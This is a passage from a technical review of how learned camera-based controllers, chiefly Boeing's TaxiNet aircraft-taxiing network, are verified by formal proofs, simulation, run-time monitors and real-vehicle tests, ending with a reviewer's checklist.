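For violent manoeuvres, the vehicle model matters much more. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) studies a controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. The controller had succeeded 90.11 per cent of the time in the conditions used to develop it, but only 16.9 per cent of 1,152 simulated trials with other road surfaces, starting states and switching points were acceptable. The team used the simulation to select safe conditions for a real Mini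 Cooper, then compared the car's behaviour with the simulation. Heading change, sideslip and turning rate (adjusted for speed) matched, but forces and roll did not. These tests did not involve perception, but the comparison is worth copying because a simulator can be reliable for only some of the quantities it predicts.

### Boeing's system off the simulator

Boeing's taxiing system was a test case in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists two Boeing test platforms, an "Iron Bird X-Plane simulation" and a small test aircraft. An iron bird is a ground rig that holds an aircraft's equipment, here apparently connected to the X-Plane flight simulator.

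On the real aircraft, the safety software detected an obstacle during taxiing and found a route around it. It also detected when the camera feed was noisy or obscured, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA does not report the number of runs, the false alarm rate or how closely the aircraft followed the centreline. It also does not mention any attempt to reproduce the simulated failures caused by morning light, the crossing runway or the aircraft's shadow.

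Much of the programme's other published work used only simulation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit that Boeing's team obtained from professional pilots. The paper describes the system as real-world, but its data come from a commercial flight simulator. Its network has about 100 layers, whereas the one Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed has 24. Although both take images of 360 by 200 pixels, Boeing seems to have supplied more than one network, and a trial of one would not validate the other.

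The engineering firm Collins Aerospace worked on what to do when the network is wrong. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a set of monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the neural network:

- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- A conventional vision program looks for the edges of the painted centreline. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS position.
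- An inertial monitor adds up accelerations when both of the others are unavailable.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, depending on its position and where it would come to rest. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

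The corrections to GPS matter because errors in velocity accumulate. An error of 5 centimetres per second becomes a position error of one metre after 20 seconds. Like the network, the vision program that supplies the corrections cannot detect a centreline that is hidden or worn away.

Cofer tested the monitors with deliberately badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The choice of times suggests that this test took place in the simulator. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Cofer and co-authors, presents the work as a demonstration, and a project page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes a "simulated defect" in the learned component. None of these accounts gives a success rate. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an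 AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, also combines a centreline-tracking network with run-time monitors, again in X-Plane.

Tests on a full-size aircraft followed in 2025. Boeing (2025) reports testing an automatic taxiing system at a NASA site in California on a Cessna Caravan, the type simulated in the taxiing proofs. Engineers sent taxi instructions from a trailer, and the pilots either followed them by hand or switched on the automatic system. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes the system as based on machine learning and the tests as part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The agenda for an August 2025 conference published by EASA (2025) lists a session on it. Boeing was still analysing the data in June 2025. It gave no failure rates and did not say whether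 the system contains any version of TaxiNet.

| Platform | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| X-Plane simulator | Thousands of scored runs and the causes of failures | A comparison with real images |
| Ground rig with X-Plane | Its use in the programme | Separate results |
| Small test aircraft, reported in 2020 | Obstacle avoided; stop when the camera was obscured | Number of runs; tracking error |
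| Cessna Caravan, 2025 | Pilots used automatic taxiing on a runway | Failure rate; details of the network |

### Designing the test

An engineer with a list of simulated failures and access to a vehicle could proceed as follows.

1. Group the failures by cause and choose a few from each group. Fifty runs that fail at the same runway crossing amount to one finding. For each failure, add a nearby safe case and one far from any failure, as in the track study.
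2. Reproduce the scene, including the sun's direction and the state of the paint. Measure what was actually achieved, because small differences in timing can change the result. A closed site is almost essential. The developers of the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) had not run controlled tests on real roads, partly because they could not repeat the traffic.
3. Repeat each case. If a failure recurs half the time, a single run misses it half the time, while five safe runs in a row have a chance of only 3 per cent.
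4. Record every image, estimate and command with its time, and measure the vehicle's true position independently of the camera. For small budgets, *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a miniature car with a printed track, a simulated copy and a tool for measuring the car's path.
5. Replay the recordings to find out why simulation and reality differed.

In the last step, the engineer first checks that the network gives the same outputs on the recorded images as it gave on the vehicle. If the outputs differ, timing or software may be the cause. Next, the engineer has the simulator draw an image for each recorded position and runs the network on both the recorded and the simulated images.

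In an example with invented estimates, the Cessna is 2 metres from the centreline and parallel to it. The network estimates the distance as 1.8 metres from the real photograph and 0.5 metres from the simulated image, and gets the heading right both times. The steering rule then gives −1.33 degrees for the photograph and −0.37 degrees for the simulated image. The Cessna's position is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the images.

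Next, the engineer feeds the recorded steering angles into the equations of motion. At 5 metres per second, an angle of −1.33 degrees should turn the aircraft by 1.33 degrees in one second. If the aircraft turned by only 0.9 degrees, the vehicle model is wrong as well, perhaps because it ignores a delay. The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a motor response time of about 0.15 seconds for very small drones, a delay that many simulators leave out.

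Replay covers only the path that the vehicle took, so it cannot show which mismatch caused the outcome. To find out, the engineer can correct one mismatch in the simulator and run the whole loop again, or put the real vehicle in the loop with simulated images.

### How little thirty safe runs prove

Track tests are slow and labor-intensive. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up one scene, and another half day for about 25 runs. Even a few dozen safe runs rule out only high failure rates.

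If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that 95 per cent confidence still allows is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Safe runs, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The five runs of the safest cases in the track study are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 runs without a failure, or about 12 half-days at the same pace. A single failure would raise the number required.

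The formula also assumes that the runs represent the conditions of later use. Thirty runs on one clear morning do not test how the controller handles a shadow that appears only after noon.

A success rate also depends on what is counted. Miao, Shen and Mitra (2025), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints*, trained a camera-guided quadrotor entirely in a realistic simulator and then flew it through real racing gates without further training. This is one of the better physical tests of a learned vision controller, with 30 flights on three tracks. Its success rate of 95.8 per cent corresponds to 115 of 120 gates. If the five misses happened on five different flights, only 25 of the 30 flights, or 83 per cent, were free of failures.

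## Checking what a finished proof leaves unproven

A success rate depends on what the testers count, and the word "verified" depends in the same way on what the analysts assumed. A reviewer can expose the assumptions by rewriting the claim as one sentence with six blanks:

If a vehicle starts anywhere in ___, every camera image is in ___, the vehicle moves according to ___, and ___ controls it, then the vehicle satisfies ___ for ___.

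The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues covers starts in the cells marked safe and all 8-by-16 images the generator can produce with its latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. It shows that an aircraft that moves according to two equations and is controlled by the small taxiing network stays within 10 metres of the centreline indefinitely.

The reviewer then asks how the analysts know that each entry fits the actual vehicle. In this case, the evidence for the entry on images is a sample of 10,000 simulator pictures. The analysts assumed the equations of motion, which leave out tyre slip and steering delay. They proved only that the conclusion follows from these entries.

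Two quick checks can end a review early. A reviewer can look for an ordinary image outside the stated set, such as a photograph of a runway crossing, and can compare the network and the program that prepares its images in the proof with those on the vehicle.

### What each image shortcut covers

| Shortcut | What the theorem covers | What could fail outside it | Evidence that would narrow the gap |
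|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken grey images | A controller that receives the same shrunken images | A larger network that receives full-size pictures | Confirmation that the vehicle runs the small network and the same shrinking program |
| Generated images | Every image the generator can draw | Scenes missing from its training images, such as crossings or shadows | Commands on new real images that stay within the ranges used in the proof |
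| Line drawings and computed scenes | Every view of the listed lines or triangles | Unlisted objects, image noise, changes in light | A survey of the site, and tests of the controller on photographs taken there |
| Error tables | The probability of failure if mistakes occur independently at the measured rates | Other lighting, or a mistake that repeats from image to image | Separate tables for each condition, and recordings of continuous runs |
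| Sampled error bounds | A vehicle whose every estimate stays inside the bound | Anything that follows an estimate outside it | Drives in service conditions, and a proof that tolerates several bad estimates in a row |

If the aircraft's own computer crops and shrinks each photograph before passing it to the small network, the 128-pixel image is the controller's true input, so using it in the proof is not a shortcut. Citing the proof in support of a larger network is a problem, however. The small network has 32 hidden units and therefore at most a few thousand coefficients, while Asaadi and colleagues describe a network for the same task with more than two million.

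A proof that uses generated images can be complete even when the images are poor. The greyscale braking proof by Akinwande and colleagues settles all 10,000 cells, but its image generator has a root mean square error of 0.186 and a structural similarity of only 0.449 on frames from their own simulated drives. They observe that the generator gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. Its training images may have shown a different scene, as may those of the colour generator, but even then the proof is weak evidence about a car that receives CARLA's images, and weaker still about one on a road.

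Comparing pixels is also an indirect way to judge a generator, because much of each picture does not affect the controller's output. A better test uses the range of steering angles that the verifier computed for each cell during the proof. A reviewer can take new photographs at measured positions, run the network on them, and check whether each steering angle falls within the range for its cell.

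In the cell worked through earlier, about 2 metres from the centreline, the range was −2.22 to −1.19 degrees. If a photograph with a skid mark gives −1.6 degrees, the proof still holds, even if the generator could never draw the mark. If a photograph gives −0.9 degrees, which is outside the range, the model is wrong for that cell, however closely the photograph resembles a generated image. The aircraft may still be safe there, but the proof no longer establishes that.

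If 2,995 independent photographs all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of photographs taken in similar conditions would fail. At one image a second, that still allows a failure about every 17 minutes.

### Two verdicts on taxiing

Katz and colleagues proved that a simulated Cessna stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. Fremont and colleagues found that an aircraft steered by Boeing's TaxiNet left the runway in 9.1 per cent of runs. Both results can be right, because the two studies set up the problem differently in almost every respect.

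| | Proof | Simulator search |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small network, 128 grey pixels | Boeing's TaxiNet |
| Place | 200 metres of runway 04, Grant County International Airport | Starts along 2,000 metres of an unnamed runway with a crossing |
| Light and weather | One set of conditions | 6 am to 6 pm, six cloud types, rain |
| Starts | Result excludes some starts near the edge that point outward | Up to 8 metres out and 30 degrees off |
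| Motion | Two equations | X-Plane |
| Main requirement | Stay within 10 metres | Come within 1.5 metres and stay there |
| Time | Unlimited | 30 seconds |

It is unclear whether the two teams used the same runway. Runway 04 at Grant County is 3,048 metres long, enough for starts up to 2,000 metres along it, but many other runways are also long enough. An airport map could rule out Runway 04 by showing that no other runway crosses it about 1,450 metres from the end.

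The proof covers only the stretch from about 300 to about 500 metres down the runway, so it excludes a crossing at 1,450 metres even if the runway is the same. It would also exclude the painted strip that misled the network in Chakraborty and Bansal's search, about 110 metres along, if they measured from the same end of the same runway.

The crossing probably explains much of the 9.1 per cent. Starts were spread evenly over 2,000 metres, so 7.5 per cent of them fell between 1,350 and 1,500 metres. The median run from that stretch strayed more than 30 metres from the centreline. If that is true along all 150 metres, at least half of these runs left the runway, and they account for between 3.75 and 7.5 of the 9.1 percentage points.

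By the same calculation, only about 400 of the 4,000 runs began on any given 200-metre stretch. TaxiNet could have kept the aircraft on the runway in all 400 and still had the same overall failure rate.

Some of the difference comes from the starting positions and headings. The Cessna reaches about 10.1 metres, just over the edge, when it starts 8 metres out and heading 30 degrees outward, even with perfect estimates and the steering rule from the proof. The simulator search allowed this start, but the proof probably leaves it undecided.

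The proof covers unlimited time, but an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second crosses the 200-metre stretch in 40 seconds. It needs up to 16 seconds, or 80 metres, to settle near the centreline. After 40 seconds, the theorem applies to an imaginary runway that keeps looking like this stretch.

An X-Plane run would contradict the proof only if the small network, with the same steering rule, started from a proved cell on that stretch in the original light and left the runway. Katz and colleagues compared nine starts with simulator images and generated ones, and the aircraft stayed on the runway every time. Even if the starts had been random, nine safe runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, so a longer search for such a run would be worthwhile.

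The proof does not cover disturbed images like the ones Julian and colleagues used to steer the Cessna off this runway. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

### Fitting the surrogate to the controller

Geng and colleagues apply the idea of comparing commands when they train the camera surrogate. Their aim is to make the following quantity small, on average over the state space:

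|C(P̂(s)) − C(P(s))|

Here P is the camera, P̂ is the surrogate that replaces it, and C is the controller. Two different pictures of the same state are equally good if they lead to the same command.

Training on commands alone would only weakly constrain the images the surrogate generates, so Geng and colleagues combine two penalties. The first is the pixel error, with more weight on pixels that affect the controller's command. They find these pixels by sliding a blank patch across each image and recording how much the command changes. The second is the squared difference between the commands for the real and generated images, multiplied by λ = 0.1.

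The tests of the surrogate covered braking in CARLA and three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill by rocking it back and forth. The table compares surrogates trained with and without the penalty on commands. Path deviation is the average difference between runs with the original images and runs with the generated images, as a share of each state variable's range.

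| System | Mean squared pixel error | Command error | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill car | 0.0023 → 0.0029 | 0.248 → 0.018 | 3.05% → 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.0008 → 0.0008 | 0.018 → 0.013 | 0.12% → 0.08% |
| Cart and pole | 0.0019 → 0.0019 | 0.038 → 0.014 | 0.46% → 0.80% |
| Braking | 0.0077 → 0.0080 | 0.026 → 0.025 | 5.28% → 4.45% |

The hill car is the best evidence for the method, since its pictures became slightly worse while its path became over 40 times closer to the original. Braking, the only system here that resembles a road vehicle, improved much less. When Geng and colleagues varied λ in a separate experiment, the same two settings gave deviations of 3.87 and 3.65 per cent. The improvement is therefore smaller than the difference between the two experiments.

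Geng and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the loop with the surrogate in it. Training lowers the average difference in commands, but a proof about the original camera would need a limit on that difference that holds in every state. An analyst could then widen every range of commands by that limit and extend the theorem to the original camera. In all four cases, the original camera is a simulator. For braking, the comparison run uses the recorded frame with the nearest distance at each step, so the reference path is also approximate.

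A surrogate fitted to one controller may also be wrong for the next. When Geng and colleagues raised λ to 100, the pixel error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as it was without the command penalty, while the paths stayed close. They write that such a model "fits the given controller rather than the camera". After retraining the controller, an engineer would have to check the surrogate again and perhaps retrain it. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this dependence by fitting their world model to the images alone.

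The two teams also disagree about hidden variables. Geng and colleagues leave them out because the limits placed on these variables have no physical meaning and make the set of images too wide. With the same verifier, their surrogate gave robustness ranges 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's. But some of that gain comes from covering fewer images, because their surrogate draws exactly one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify.

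A surrogate that produces one image per state is inadequate for taxiing, because the camera can see either a painted dash or a gap between dashes in the same state, and the surrogate would have to produce something in between. Adding the distance along the runway as a third state variable would solve this but require many more cells. Changes in light would still need their own variables.

### A simpler controller with a sampled margin

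Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, avoid modelling the camera altogether. They replace the image controller with simpler controllers that receive the true state, and then add a margin for the difference:

1. Divide the starting states into regions. Train small networks to imitate the image controller's commands, with different networks for different parts of the state space.
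2. Compute the reachable set for each small network with the tool POLAR.
3. From 60 random starts in each region, run the vehicle with the image controller and again with the small one. Record the largest distance between the two paths at any moment.
4. Sort the 60 distances and take the 58th.
5. Widen the reachable set by that distance. If the widened set lies inside the goal at the end of the run, report the starting states as safe.

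The choice of the 58th distance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes no particular distribution of errors. If a new start comes from the same distribution as the 60 samples, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th is therefore at least 58/61, or 95.1 per cent. With fewer than 19 samples, the method gives no finite margin at 95 per cent confidence.

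A second version compares the controllers' commands instead of their paths and widens the range of commands at every step. The team tested both versions on a pendulum, the hill car, and the cart and pole. They also tried conformal prediction alone, without a reachable set.

| System | Safe cells found, path margin | Safe cells found, command margin | Safe cells found, sampling alone | Wrong "safe" verdicts, path margin |
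|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79.4% | 40.5% | 65.6% | 0.15% |
| Hill car | 72.1% | 26.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |
| Cart and pole | 74.5% | 72.4% | 67.0% | Under 0.01% |

Each verification took about six hours. Using the path margin found the most safe cells, probably because widening the range of commands instead makes the reachable set grow at every step. The last column also relies on simulation, because the team counted a cell as truly safe if ten random runs from it all reached the goal.

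The method assumes that starting states are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the camera gives one image per state. To test the second assumption, Geng and colleagues added random errors to the state before generating each image. At the larger of the two published noise levels, the share of safe pendulum cells that the method found with the path margin fell from 79.4 to 52.7 per cent, with almost no cells wrongly labelled safe. The noise made the method more cautious, which is better than wrongly labelling cells safe, but random errors in position are a milder test than rain or shadow.

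The published theorem gives a 95 per cent probability that the widened set contains the paths from all starts in the region, but conformal prediction supports this only for one new random start. Around one start in 20 could have a distance larger than the margin. Its path may still stay inside the widened set, which usually has some slack, but this isn't guaranteed. The procedure also retrains the small networks until the measured difference is acceptable, so the final margin should come from fresh runs not used in that process.

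Ninety-five per cent is also far below what aviation requires. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerns a system at design assurance level A, which covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. For large aircraft, the usual target is fewer than one such failure per billion flight hours. A theorem is also only part of the case for certification. He and Schumann note in their work on centreline tracking that EASA's guidelines for machine learning list many assurance objectives.

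Still, this approach could be applied to a real camera more directly than the others, because it needs recorded runs instead of a formula for the images. For taxiing, the simple controller already exists as the steering rule with perfect estimates of position and heading. An analyst could measure how far the camera-steered aircraft departs from the path this controller would follow and widen the reachable set accordingly. With 64 regions, as in the pendulum test, this would take 3,840 runs on the aircraft, or about 154 half-days at the pace of the pedestrian tests at GoMentum Station.

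### Must the camera model be geometric?

Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that existing abstractions of the camera "are only tested on a set of samples" and therefore lack formal guarantees, and that verification needs an explicit model of how an image forms. Katz and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier, writing that an exact mapping from state to image "often does not exist in complicated, real-world scenarios".

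The strongest argument for geometry is that it can be inspected. An engineer can measure the width of a runway and the focal length of a camera, and if a prediction is wrong, can find which number caused the error. An engineer can't check the taxiing generator's 232,000 parameters this way. Geometry also covers every position in a cell by calculation, whereas a generator has to infer the images between its training examples.

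Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing proof is conditional on its images, just as the taxiing proof is. No theorem connects its black-and-white drawing of two runway edges with a photograph. The evidence that a pinhole model fits a particular camera comes from measurements, which are also samples. Reserving the word "proof" for geometric models would hide this condition.

Katz and colleagues' image generator does not cover most of the variety in skid marks, wet asphalt and worn paint. They are right that nobody can write down an exact formula for these, but a learned model can include rain only if it is trained on pictures of rain.

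The clean stretch might be simple enough to model with geometry. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use 68 units per pixel for each line, so two edges and an unbroken centreline would take about 26,000 units for a 128-pixel image, compared with 1,024 in the generator. That the generator needs less computation is a better argument for using it here than the complexity of the scene.

*Bridging Dimensions* objects that nobody can guarantee a GAN's accuracy, and that an exact camera model takes a lot of effort and has to be rebuilt for each system. Both points are fair, but the paper acknowledges that its own method gives up a guarantee covering every starting state.

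A geometric model seems the better choice for painted markings on a site whose owner controls what stands there, because someone can check the list of objects. A learned model with physical variables, such as the height of the sun, is more promising where light and texture affect the controller's commands. Either model can support a proof if the claim is limited to a stated set of images and someone tests the controller on photographs from outside the data used to build the model.

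### A short checklist

- Fill in all six blanks of the claim. Treat anything the analysts do not state as an assumption.
- Confirm that the vehicle runs the same network, image preparation, steering rule and update rate as the proof.
- Find three ordinary images that the camera model cannot produce, and ask for tests on them.
- Check that the verifier finished every cell that a run can enter.
- Compare commands on new photographs with the ranges in the proof, using other days and other stretches of road or runway.
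- For every percentage, ask whether it counts starts, images, cells or runs, and how the analysts drew them.
- List the changes that would require a new analysis, such as retraining the network, moving the camera or repainting the markings.
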